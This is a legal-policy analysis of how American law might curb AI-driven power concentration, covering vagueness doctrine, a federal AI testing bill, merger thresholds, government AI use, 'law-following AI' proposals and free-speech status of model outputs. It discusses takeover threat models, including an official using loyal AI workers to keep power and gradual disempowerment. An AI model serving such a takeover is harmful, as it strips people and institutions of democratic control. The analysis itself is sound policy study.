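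The grocer in *Cohen Grocery* was charged under a wartime food law over the price of sugar. The Court objected that the law set no limit on what a jury might consider in deciding whether a price was unjust, and noted that judges around the country had already applied it in conflicting ways. In *Cline*, Chief Justice Taft objected that jurors deciding on a reasonable profit would be settling a question of economic policy that belonged to the legislature. Labeling these laws civil would not have saved them. In 1925 the Court applied *Cohen Grocery* to a contract dispute between sugar companies, explaining that the fault was requiring people to obey something that was no standard at all.

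In *National Dairy*, the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to a ban on "unreasonably low" prices, even though that phrase sounds no clearer than "unreasonable". The government had accused the company of selling milk below cost to destroy its competitors. The company could look up its own costs, and it knew its own purpose.

The failures may be partly due to their period, when many justices distrusted price controls of any kind. That cannot be the whole explanation, because *Johnson* relied on *Cohen Grocery* in 2015. The majority observed that the law had been void even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly be an unreasonable price.

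*International Harvester* is the most awkward precedent for Case B, the ten years of lawful handovers to AI. A ban on pushing human influence below its proper level would force a company to compare the present with a society that had developed without AI. Antitrust lawyers also use hypotheticals, such as what customers would have paid without a cartel. But they use them to calculate damages after a court has found conduct that precedent condemns, so the hypothetical doesn't define the offence. A rule about a company's present share of a defined market, like the thresholds in merger law, avoids the problem.

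### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The programme would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". Most of the incidents the bill lists match or resemble those in the state laws, such as loss of control, weaponisation and threats to critical infrastructure. But the list also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

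Few people seem to have paid this item much attention. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supportive post from a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, omits it from its list of the bill's targets.

The phrase causes little constitutional trouble as a subject for testing, because no company has to obey it. The bill would require developers to take part in the programme and to hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused, or that deployed a system without taking part, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. If the tests suggested that a system would damage the labour market, the developer would receive a report and could still release the system. Officials would have to decide what "erosion" means, but a bad definition would lead to a poor test rather than an unfair fine. Developers must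 also provide whatever is "necessary to carry out the program", and a company might not know whether that includes data about its customers' staffing. But the duty arises only when the department asks, and the request would make clear what it wants.

Suppose Congress used the same phrase in a ban, with the same daily fine for deploying a system that causes such an erosion. "Significant" might survive, given what the *Johnson* majority said about words of degree. "Erosion" needs a baseline, and the developer would have to choose between last year's labour market, the one before chatbots, and one that might have existed without its product. "Healthy" is less clear, because it could refer to low unemployment, rising wages or a stable workers' share of GDP, and AI could push these in different directions. "Civil liberties" mostly has a settled meaning as a set of limits on government, so a private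 developer would find few cases on how a product erodes them. Only "economic competition" has a body of precedent comparable to the one Holmes relied on, and antitrust law already covers many of those harms.

The ban's other terms would make it harder to defend against a vagueness challenge. It would not require intent or knowledge, its fine would have a minimum but no maximum, and the bill does not specify whether the fine is civil or criminal. A court would have good reasons to apply a strict vagueness test, and the ban would probably fail even a lenient one.

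Judges could try to save a vague law by reading it narrowly. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited a vague federal law on "honest services" fraud to bribes and kickbacks, which earlier cases had clearly condemned. If judges did the same to a law against structural or diffuse AI harms, it would forbid little that antitrust and civil rights law don't already. State legislatures have even less reason to count on a narrow reading, because federal courts have no power to narrow state laws, as the Supreme Court noted in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972).

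The word "and" creates a separate problem. Read literally, the item covers only an incident that erodes civil liberties, competition and labour markets together. The drafters used "or" between the items on the list, so the "and" within this one is harder to dismiss as loose writing. On that reading, the item would not cover Case A, the takeover with loyal AI workers, because an official who refuses to leave office damages civil liberties but may leave competition and labour markets intact. Case B might erode all three, but a ten-year drift is hard to describe as an "incident".

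The government could argue that any one of the three kinds of erosion joined by "and" is enough. Such arguments can go either way, and the Supreme Court split six to three over an "and" in a sentencing law in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024). Replacing the word with "or" would let the department test for each kind of erosion separately, without creating a constitutional problem. In a ban, keeping "and" would put fewer companies at risk but make the rule no clearer, because a company that can't recognise an unhealthy labour market can't recognise one combined with two other harms either. The bill partly makes up for the "and" by requiring the department's plan for permanent federal oversight, due within 360 days, to assess whether tested systems could threaten competition, including in labour markets, or undermine civil liberties.

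### xAI's suit over training data

California's AB 2013 gives some idea of how courts treat a loosely worded duty that concerns a company's own records. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law was too vague. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it on March 4, 2026, eight days before the Ninth Circuit's ruling on the children's law.

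*California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes his order at length. Bernal allowed that "high-level summary" might not be perfectly clear by itself, but it came with a list of twelve topics, such as where the datasets came from and whether they include personal information. xAI objected that the law does not define "dataset", and Bernal replied that xAI used the word with ease throughout its own complaint. xAI also argued that a company can't know what else to include because the list is not exhaustive. Bernal reasoned that if a law with no list of factors can be clear enough, a law with an incomplete list probably is too. He declined to decide whether the law covers systems licensed from other developers, because xAI had brought an as-applied challenge and had not alleged that it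 had any such systems.

Other companies' behaviour probably hurt xAI's case in practice. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had published their summaries without suing. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI published a limited summary the day after it sued. But the law's weak point, according to Sokhansanj, is that it doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be, and the attorney general had issued no guidance by January.

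Bernal found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on the evidence so far, and he reached the same conclusion on its First Amendment claim. xAI has appealed on both grounds. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer at the November 18 hearing where the state's power to demand information ends. The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by November 28, and the law remains in force.

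The two California rulings aren't perfectly comparable, because one came from an appeals court reviewing a challenge to whole provisions and the other from a trial judge hearing one company's complaint. Still, the laws clearly differ. xAI can answer the training data law's twelve questions from its own files, but a website subject to the children's law can't look up whether some child has lost sleep. A duty to report which government jobs a model performs would resemble the training data law, while a duty to avoid "harm to democracy" would resemble the children's law.

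### The drafter's order of work

These cases suggest an order in which to write a provision on structural harm.

1. Name the act. It should be something that a person or company does at an identifiable time, such as deploying a system, buying a competitor or handing over an official's duties.
2. Choose a measure that exists in the real world and that the regulated party can check. Cost worked in *National Dairy*, and "real value" failed in *International Harvester*.
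3. Set the threshold, preferably as a number. A word such as "significant" is safer when it applies to a known quantity, or when earlier cases have given it a meaning.
4. Specify the state of mind, and attach it to facts that the defendant can know. A company can know that it removed the last human reviewer from a process. It can't know that it "materially harmed" society if nobody has defined the harm.
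5. Pick the enforcer and give it written criteria. In *Hoffman Estates* the village's own officials disagreed about which goods the ordinance covered, and the justices were worried by this even though they upheld the law.
6. Offer advance guidance. The village let any business petition for an interpretive rule, and the Court observed that regulations can often clarify an uncertain economic standard.

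The order matters because the later steps can't fix flaws in the first two. California's children's law had a knowledge requirement, and only the state attorney general could enforce it, but these limits did not make up for its failure to define the harm.

Case A is manageable under this scheme. A statute could list the official decisions that a human must make and forbid officials from knowingly assigning them to software. Both the act and the measure would be clear, so such a rule need not be vague, though other limits may apply to it. The vagueness doctrine therefore doesn't explain why the frontier AI laws don't address bloodless takeovers.

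Case B fails at the first step because no single act causes the harm. A drafter can still regulate pieces of it, such as lending decisions that no human reviews, but each rule covers only part of the drift, and firms will operate just under any numerical threshold in the statute. A single ban on causing the whole drift, with immediate fines, is very likely beyond the power of any American legislature.

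A legislature can also address general words to an agency, which makes them specific before anyone is punished. The law behind *Cohen Grocery* had punished grocers for unfair prices. During the Second World War, Congress instead told an administrator to set price ceilings that were "generally fair and equitable", and punished sales above the published figures. The Supreme Court upheld that system in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), rejecting the claim that Congress had given away its lawmaking power. The Federal Trade Commission Act has banned "unfair methods of competition" since 1914, but a first-time violator usually faces an order to stop, and pays a penalty only if it disobeys the order. A legislature could likewise instruct an agency to preserve human influence over some part of the economy, and make companies liable only after the agency had issued a specific rule or order. Vagueness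 would then be a smaller problem than delegation, meaning how much policy a legislature may leave to an agency. Courts have not decided whether an aim as contested as human influence would give an agency enough direction.

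## Regulating ownership, market power and official use of AI

A legislature that cannot ban the loss of human influence can still decide who may own an AI company, which competitors it may buy, and which official tasks software may perform. Such rules name an act and a responsible party, as the vagueness cases require. They also regulate structure and conduct rather than speech, so courts usually review them more leniently. An AI company could still argue that a rule about its ownership burdens its expression, because much of what it sells is text. The Supreme Court eventually rejected similar arguments from newspapers, broadcasters, cable companies and TikTok.

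### Four structural rules that survived the First Amendment

| Case | Rule | Level of scrutiny | Why it survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) | The Sherman Act, applied to newspapers that kept rivals out of a news cooperative | None named; the Court treated the Act as an ordinary business law | Publishers have no right to combine to stop others from publishing |
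| *FCC v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* (1978) | No new common ownership of a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same community | Close to rational basis | Frequencies were scarce, and the rules ignored content |
| *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994 and 1997) | Cable systems must carry local broadcast stations | Intermediate | Congress had good evidence of a threat to local stations, and the burden was small |
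| *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) | App stores and hosting companies may not serve TikTok unless its Chinese parent sells it | Intermediate | The government had an important interest, unrelated to content, in keeping users' data from a foreign adversary |

The Associated Press supplied news to more than 1,200 newspapers. Its by-laws forbade members to sell news to outsiders and made it hard for a member's local competitor to join. Excluded papers could still buy from rival news agencies, but the Supreme Court found an unlawful restraint of trade. Justice Black wrote that the Constitution guarantees the freedom to publish, but not the "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing". The court order did not restrict the cooperative's editorial decisions and only barred members from considering competition when they admitted new papers. If the leading AI developers agreed to deny a newcomer chips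 or training data, the same antitrust law would apply to them, regardless of their models' output.

The cross-ownership rules went further because they applied to owners who had done nothing wrong. In 1975 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped granting broadcast licences to the owner of a daily newspaper in the same community, and in 16 of the most extreme cases it ordered owners to break up existing combinations. Although the evidence that common ownership narrowed the news was inconclusive, the Supreme Court accepted the FCC's prediction because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one and nobody had a right to a licence. The FCC repealed the newspaper rules in 2017, and the Court upheld the repeal in 2021.

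That leniency probably doesn't extend to AI. In *Turner* (1994), the Court tied it to the physical limits of the radio spectrum and refused to apply it to cable merely because the cable market was concentrated. A shortage of AI chips looks more like an economic condition than a physical one. A cross-ownership rule for AI companies and news outlets would therefore probably face intermediate scrutiny, which requires better evidence than the FCC had.

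*Turner* gives some idea of how much evidence that is. Congress believed that cable operators would drop local stations that competed with them for advertising, so it made larger systems set aside up to a third of their channels for local stations. In 1994 the Court sent the case back because the government had not shown that the danger was real. After 18 more months of fact-finding, five justices upheld the law. Nearly 95% of cable systems had not needed to drop any programming to comply. The majority gave considerable weight to Congress's forecasts, as long as substantial evidence supported them. That deference would help a legislature that acted against gradual disempowerment before it happened, but a challenger could cite Jedlička's objection that societies fight back as evidence that the forecast was weak.

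In *TikTok*, the justices assumed without deciding that the forced sale raised a First Amendment issue. The government defended the law by arguing that China could collect data on 170 million American users and covertly manipulate what they saw. The Court relied only on data collection, after concluding that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, and stressed that its decision was narrow. A legislature that wanted to force the sale of an American-owned AI company would need a different justification, and no court has decided whether fear of a domestic owner's power would be enough.

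A law's purpose may matter more than which owners it regulates. In *Moody v. NetChoice* the Court rejected an interest in correcting the balance of opinion on private platforms, but in *Turner* it accepted an interest in the public receiving information from many sources. The two decisions are compatible largely because a cable operator controlled the wire into the home, which viewers could not easily bypass. By contrast, someone who dislikes one chatbot can open another. An AI law would be more likely to survive a challenge if it regulated a real bottleneck, such as control of chips or of the app stores through which people reach AI services, and stated its aim as competition or security.

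Singling out a few speakers is also legally risky. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on paper and ink because its exemption left one newspaper company paying about two-thirds of the total, even though Minnesota had not tried to censor anyone. An ownership limit that applied only to chatbot makers above a certain size would resemble that tax, while one that covered cloud computing, chips and models alike would look more like the Sherman Act.

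### How merger law measures concentration

The Clayton Act of 1914 bans mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly", but it sets no numerical threshold. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that a merger is presumptively illegal if it gives one firm an undue share of a market and significantly increases concentration there. It held that a 30% share was clearly undue. Federal antitrust agencies have since published guidelines that turn this test into numerical thresholds.

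Their main measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The Justice Department's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* defines it as the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. The index approaches zero when there are many small firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 40% adds 1,600 points while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total.

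Suppose four companies sell AI models, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. The HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. If the two smallest merge, their combined 30% share contributes 900 points instead of 500, so the index rises by 400 to 3,400. In general, a merger between firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, here 2 × 20 × 10, because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount.

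Under *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The 2010 guidelines had required an HHI above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200 points, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The 2023 guidelines returned to the HHI figures that the agencies had used from 1982 until 2010.

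| Invented market and merger | HHI before | Rise | HHI after | Presumed illegal under 2010 figures? | Under 2023 figures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%; the firms with 20% and 10% merge | 3,000 | 400 | 3,400 | Yes | Yes |
| Shares of 30, 20, 15, 15, 10 and 10%; the two smallest merge | 1,950 | 200 | 2,150 | No | Yes |
| The four firms of the first market, at half their shares, beside fifty firms with 1% each; the firms with 10% and 5% merge | 800 | 100 | 900 | No | No |

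The four-firm merger meets the HHI test under either version. It does not meet the separate market-share test, which requires more than 30%, because the merged firm has exactly 30%.

The last row shows the measure's weakness. The same two companies merge, but the presumption disappears because the market now includes fifty small sellers of other software. Lawyers in merger cases therefore fight hard over how to define the market. For AI, they could argue about whether a chatbot competes with a search engine, and whether to measure shares by revenue, users or computing power. A statute on power concentration that used the HHI would need to settle those questions or instruct an agency to do so.

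The 2023 thresholds still apply. Despite speculation that the Trump administration would withdraw them, WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) reports that the heads of both agencies confirmed them in February 2025, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* describes them as continuing to shape merger review. They don't bind judges, and companies can rebut the presumption with evidence that competition would survive. But the guidelines can also affect deals that never reach a court. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) recalls concerns that they would lead the agencies to investigate some mergers more extensively and deter companies from attempting others. Companies aren't fined just for pushing an index past 1,800. The threshold serves as a warning to them and helps a court decide which side has to produce more evidence. This is a useful model for drafters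 who want a numerical threshold for a harm that can only be roughly measured by a number.

### What antitrust leaves out

Merger thresholds don't cover a company that grows without merging. Suppose the company with 40% of the invented market builds a better model and customers move to it, until the shares are 70, 15, 10 and 5%. The HHI rises from 3,000 to 5,250, more than five times the increase that the merger caused, but there is no deal for the agencies to review. The Sherman Act does cover single firms, and its loose wording survived a vagueness challenge, but it doesn't forbid a company from being large. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court distinguished wilfully acquiring or maintaining monopoly power from growth through a superior product, business skill or historical accident. If scale is an advantage in AI, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested, much of the concentration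 may come from lawful growth.

Antitrust law also does little to limit political power. According to the Congressional Research Service, lower courts have often read the Clayton Act as mainly about economic welfare. The Supreme Court, which could correct that reading, has not decided a merger case on its merits since the 1970s. The Sherman Act does not cover a company's use of its AI profits to lobby for favourable laws. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Court held that railroads did not violate the Act by campaigning for laws that would hurt truckers, even though they intended that harm.

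Labour displacement falls outside antitrust law for a different reason. The 2023 merger guidelines pay more attention to workers, but the test is whether a merger between employers would weaken competition to hire them. An employer that replaces 10,000 workers with software has not restrained trade. Its competitors can do the same, and if they all act independently, Case B, the ten years of lawful handovers to AI, can occur in a perfectly competitive market with a low HHI. Competition may even speed it up, as Kulveit and colleagues argue.

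Congress could go further than antitrust law, as it once did with electricity. By the early 1930s, a few groups of holding companies controlled most of the private power industry. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to generally confine each holding company to a single integrated system and to simplify corporate structures that were "unduly or unnecessarily" complicated. The SEC could act even if a company had broken no other law. The Supreme Court upheld the Act twice in 1946. In *American Power & Light Co. v. SEC*, it rejected claims that such wording was too vague and gave the agency too much lawmaking power, finding enough guidance in the Act's purpose and the industry's known abuses. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

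This is the best precedent for regulating companies that became large through growth. A law that separated ownership of frontier models from ownership of cloud computing, or capped one owner's share of the country's AI chips, would resemble the 1935 Act, and Congress plainly has power over interstate commerce in these markets. The lack of federal limits on concentrated ownership of AI infrastructure is therefore largely Congress's choice, although developers would argue that they differ from power companies because they publish content. States have antitrust laws and the EU has strong competition powers, each subject to separate limits.

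None of these laws would do much about Case A, the takeover with loyal AI workers. A supplier with only 10% of the market could provide every AI worker in one governor's office. The state, like any customer, could limit how much it buys from one company, but using five suppliers would be no safer if all their AI workers obey the governor.

### Binding the government's own use of AI

Drafters have more freedom to regulate public agencies. Legislatures create most agencies, fund them and define their duties, and an agency has no free-speech right against the legislature that created it. Congress can bind federal agencies, and a state legislature can bind its own state's agencies.

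Congress's bluntest tool is to bar funding for AI systems that perform a named function. The Antideficiency Act already forbids federal employees to spend more than Congress has appropriated. But Congress can't use a funding ban to do what it could not do directly. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a rider that cut off the salaries of three named officials whom a House committee considered subversive.

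The federal wiretap law of 1968 provides a working model for human sign-off and logging. It listed the senior Justice Department officials who could authorise an application for a wiretap. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the Supreme Court excluded wiretap evidence because the attorney general's executive assistant, who was not on the list, had approved the application. The law also requires investigators to record what they intercept in a way that guards against editing, and to give the recordings to a judge to be sealed. Prosecutors can lose evidence by breaking these rules, which gives them a reason to comply.

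A statute on official use of AI could say that only a named human officer may order an arrest, cut off a benefit or send police to a building, that the system must record each instruction and each refusal in a log outside the agency's control, and that an unsigned order has no legal effect. It would also need to limit officials' workload, because an official who signs 2,000 machine recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to make a decision.

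Rules that the executive branch writes for itself are easier to change than statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes the best-known one, a Defense Department directive requiring weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), President Trump replaced a Biden-era directive on military and intelligence AI that had centred on civil rights and privacy, and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its weapons policy. Trump or any later president could rewrite the new policy just as easily, whereas a statute would bind them until Congress changed it.

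### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

Human signatures preserve a check by keeping people in the process. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose building the check into the software instead. They worry about AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and call those that would break the law for their principals "AI henchmen". They think a government staffed largely by such agents would be far more prone to tyranny.

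The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues has two parts. The law would place duties directly on AI agents, about as broad as those on people and including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. It would then require developers to design agents that reliably meet those duties, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, even when their principals want otherwise. Earlier scholars imagined translating a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because current systems can read statutes and cases, and future agents could consult a lawyer when the answer is unclear. For government agents, they prefer design requirements to lawsuits because immunity rules often protect officials and the state from paying for unlawful acts. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) adds that before an agent receives government power, somebody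 should verify that it obeys the law when instructed not to.

The idea draws on agency law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that agency law assumes human agents keep an independent duty to obey the law, which stops employers from profiting by having subordinates break it. An AI agent has no such duty unless a legislature creates one.

In Case A, a law-following system could replace all the governor's staff and still block the takeover, because it would refuse to help the governor stay in office after losing the election. The difficulty is deciding what counts as unlawful. A February 2025 executive order forbids federal employees to advance, as the position of the United States, an interpretation of law that contradicts the President's or the attorney general's. If a federal AI system relied on those same interpretations, it would refuse only orders that the President had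 already conceded were illegal. A statute would have to name sources that outrank the official the system serves, such as a court judgment or a certified election result.

Another objection is that human law fits machines poorly. Many offences depend on intent, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that such concepts don't transfer straightforwardly to AI systems. It adds that some acts are harmless when one person does them but damaging at superhuman speed or scale. Legislators wrote most laws with human limits in mind, so an AI system could obey all of them and still cause serious harm. This is a bigger problem for Case B than for Case A, because every handover in Case B is lawful and there is nothing to refuse.

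O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, accepts part of this criticism. He writes that law always has gaps and that clever systems will find them. He imagines a system that combines purchased data, street cameras, intelligence and mortgage applications, looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. Even if all the data were collected lawfully, a government could use the system against its opponents and spare its friends, and defendants rarely manage to prove selective prosecution.

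He proposes that Congress approve the riskiest systems one at a time, roughly as the Senate confirms senior officials. Congress would list protected uses, perhaps criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployment, and ban AI from them by default. Testing and narrow systems would be exempt. To deploy any other system for these uses, the President would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its users and its test results, and Congress would vote on a bill allowing only that system. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. The structure resembles the Posse Comitatus Act, which keeps the regular military out of domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly permits it.

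The requirement of a full bill matters legally because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision without passing a law. A provision that let a single committee approve or reject AI systems would probably fail for the same reason. O'Keefe's version avoids the problem but is slower, because both houses must pass each approval and the President must sign it or Congress must override a veto. He concedes that a gridlocked Congress might cripple useful projects, and recommends giving Congress its own technical office with separate majority and minority staff.

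A supplier can also set limits by contract, but those limits depend on the government accepting them. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply chain risk during a disagreement over how the military could use AI. With a statute, suppliers would not have to negotiate such limits in each contract.

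### The President's own powers

Congress can't regulate everything a president does, with or without AI. The usual starting point is Justice Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the case that stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. Jackson wrote that a president who defies a statute can rely only on the powers the Constitution gives the office, minus any it gives Congress over the same subject. Some presidential powers remain even then. For example, Congress could not require a human panel to approve pardons, because the Constitution gives the pardon power to the President alone. Congress has a stronger legal basis for regulating AI in the armed forces, since the Constitution expressly lets it make rules for governing them, though a president would object to any rule that dictated decisions in battle.

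Presidents have also ignored rules of this kind. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration intercepted some international calls without the court orders that Congress had required, claiming inherent constitutional authority to do so. The Supreme Court never ruled on that claim. Secret programmes can run for years before anyone can sue, so a logging rule needs to require that the logs go to someone outside the executive branch, perhaps a court or a committee of Congress.

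The strictest limit is on Congress's power to protect the officials who enforce the rules from dismissal. The FTC has long been the model of an agency that turns general legal language into specific orders, and a president could dismiss its commissioners only for cause. In March 2025 President Trump fired two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging cause. On June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the for-cause protection was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president, who must be able to remove those who exercise it. Under the decision, executive power includes writing binding rules, deciding cases inside the agency and suing in court. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had protected FTC commissioners for 90 years.

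The Constitution now prevents Congress from making a federal AI regulator with ordinary powers independent of the President. That matters for power concentration because the President may be the one concentrating power, or may be a friend of the company doing so. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* describes the FTC as now just as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. The TikTok law had already shown how much a law's effect depends on who enforces it. Days after the Supreme Court upheld it, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended the delay several times in 2025.

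The Court ruled differently on the Federal Reserve the same day, siding in *Trump v. Cook* with a governor whom the President had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the central bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. Under either reading, a new AI agency would have trouble qualifying for the same protection, since it would have no predecessor like the early national banks.

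Congress still has some options. In *Slaughter* the majority distinguished bodies whose powers are only "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply assist Congress. An office that inspected government AI systems and reported to Congress, without issuing orders or suing anyone, would probably fit this category, as would O'Keefe's technical office. The Congressional Research Service also lists procedural checks, such as requiring a quorum before an agency may act, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party. These checks can stop an agency from doing harm but can't make it act, and a president who wanted no enforcement could fire enough members to leave it without a quorum.

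*Slaughter* also weakens human sign-off as a safeguard. Congress can require an official's signature, but if that official heads an agency, the President can fire anyone who refuses and look for someone who will sign. It is unclear whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officers and civil servants from removal, because the Court did not address them directly and its older decisions allowed some limits. Even an official without protection provides some check, because a replacement takes time to find, may need Senate confirmation, and may also refuse, whereas a president could change the instructions of an AI workforce in an afternoon.

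The decision interprets Article II of the US Constitution, which creates the presidency and does not govern how states organise their own executives. A state can therefore give an AI regulator fixed terms and protection from dismissal by the governor, if its own constitution allows. Most states also elect their attorney general separately, so the governor in Case A could not fire the attorney general.

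## Regulating what models say: the First Amendment and model outputs

Rules about ownership, mergers and official use don't govern what AI systems tell people. But what these systems say can contribute to the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect, because a model that supplies most of someone's news and advice can shape what they believe. A legislature might want to stop chatbots from favouring their makers' political interests, or to cap the share of news articles that AI may write. Either rule would face strict review if the First Amendment protects model output as fully as human speech, and probably less strict review if it doesn't. No controlling court has decided whether it does, and legal scholars disagree.

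### The argument from readers

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) concede in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* that a program has no constitutional rights. But they argue that a law on a model's output would burden the rights of the model's makers, the people who read its output and those who use it to write.

A model's makers choose its training data and correct it with human feedback, much as a publisher hires reporters and sets up a newsroom. Volokh and colleagues doubt that this is enough to earn the makers First Amendment protection for the model's answers. Hiring and firing also affect what a company says, and the First Amendment can't protect every such decision. Nobody at the company has written or even seen most of the answers. People who write with a model have a simpler claim. Federal appeals courts protect people who film the police in public because a recording helps them speak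 later, and a model can help in the same way.

Arguments for protecting model outputs under the First Amendment rely mainly on readers' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans file a request before the post office would deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. The senders were foreign governments with doubtful rights, so the Court relied on the rights of the recipients. Similarly, a ban on Aristotle's books would violate his readers' rights, even though Aristotle has none. A state ban on AI output that criticised the government would be censorship even if no human had written the criticism, and a theory that left courts unable to strike it down would be hard to accept.

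*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) replies that a listener can't turn a noise into speech. Speech requires intention, so a falling tree communicates nothing even if someone hears it. The analogy fits chatbots poorly, since people can learn tax law from a chatbot. But the reply does identify a gap in the precedents, because the foreign governments in *Lamont* intended to communicate.

The argument from readers may also apply too broadly. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) broadly accepts the argument but warns that almost any rule about a product that produces text affects somebody's right to receive that text. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court used similar reasoning to strike down a Vermont privacy law that restricted the sale of records showing which drugs doctors prescribe. If courts applied that reasoning to every chatbot rule, much ordinary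 consumer protection law would be at risk.

### The argument that outputs are no one's speech

*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) considers each possible speaker and concludes that a model's outputs are not the protected speech of any of them. Under current law, an AI system has no rights of its own. Unlike a video game designer, who tells a particular story, an AI developer wants a system that can say almost anything, including things the developer would reject. A model asked for its favourite number could give any of infinitely many answers, and its makers would agree with few of them. Salib compares developers to parents, who do not speak through their children. Users ask questions to hear something new, so the answers aren't their speech either. A company's rights come from those of its people, so it can't have a right that none of them has.

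Salib would still give outputs some protection. He argues that courts should treat a law on outputs like a law on listening or on loudspeakers, which burdens speech only indirectly and faces intermediate scrutiny or a looser test. This partly answers the censorship example, because a ban on criticising the government would fail intermediate scrutiny too. Salib, who advises the Center for AI Safety, wants the gentler test because he thinks effective safety laws must restrict dangerous outputs well before they cause a catastrophe. He expects that laws narrow enough to survive strict scrutiny would provide far less safety. That makes the choice of test important, but it doesn't establish which test is legally correct.

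The comparison with parents is the weakest part of his case. Parents can't retrain a child until it stops giving a certain answer, but developers do something close to that with models. Some developers also advertise the outlook they want their models to have. In a complaint quoted in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026), xAI describes its chatbot Grok as built to answer "without regard to political correctness". A company that trains a model towards a stated outlook has a better claim that it is speaking through the model than one that only wants accurate answers.

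Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, objects that if the First Amendment covers only human expression, someone has to work out which texts humans wrote, and no tool does this reliably. OpenAI withdrew its own text classifier in 2023 because it was inaccurate. Branum expects that governments and platforms would instead ask people to prove they are human. That proof would not show who wrote a given post, and human writers would lose some of their anonymity. She grants that the problem does not arise when a law regulates a known chatbot provider. It would arise for the cap on AI-written news, since an enforcer would have to decide how much of each article a person wrote.

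### Asking whose rights a law burdens

Some writers want courts to judge each law or each output separately. Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, would have courts look at evidence linking an output to people, such as how much of the training data people created and how much prompts shaped the result. He thinks that link still exists for today's chatbots. Branum would ask whose rights a given law burdens and whether the burden is justified. This test is more useful to people drafting laws because it doesn't depend on how each sentence was produced.

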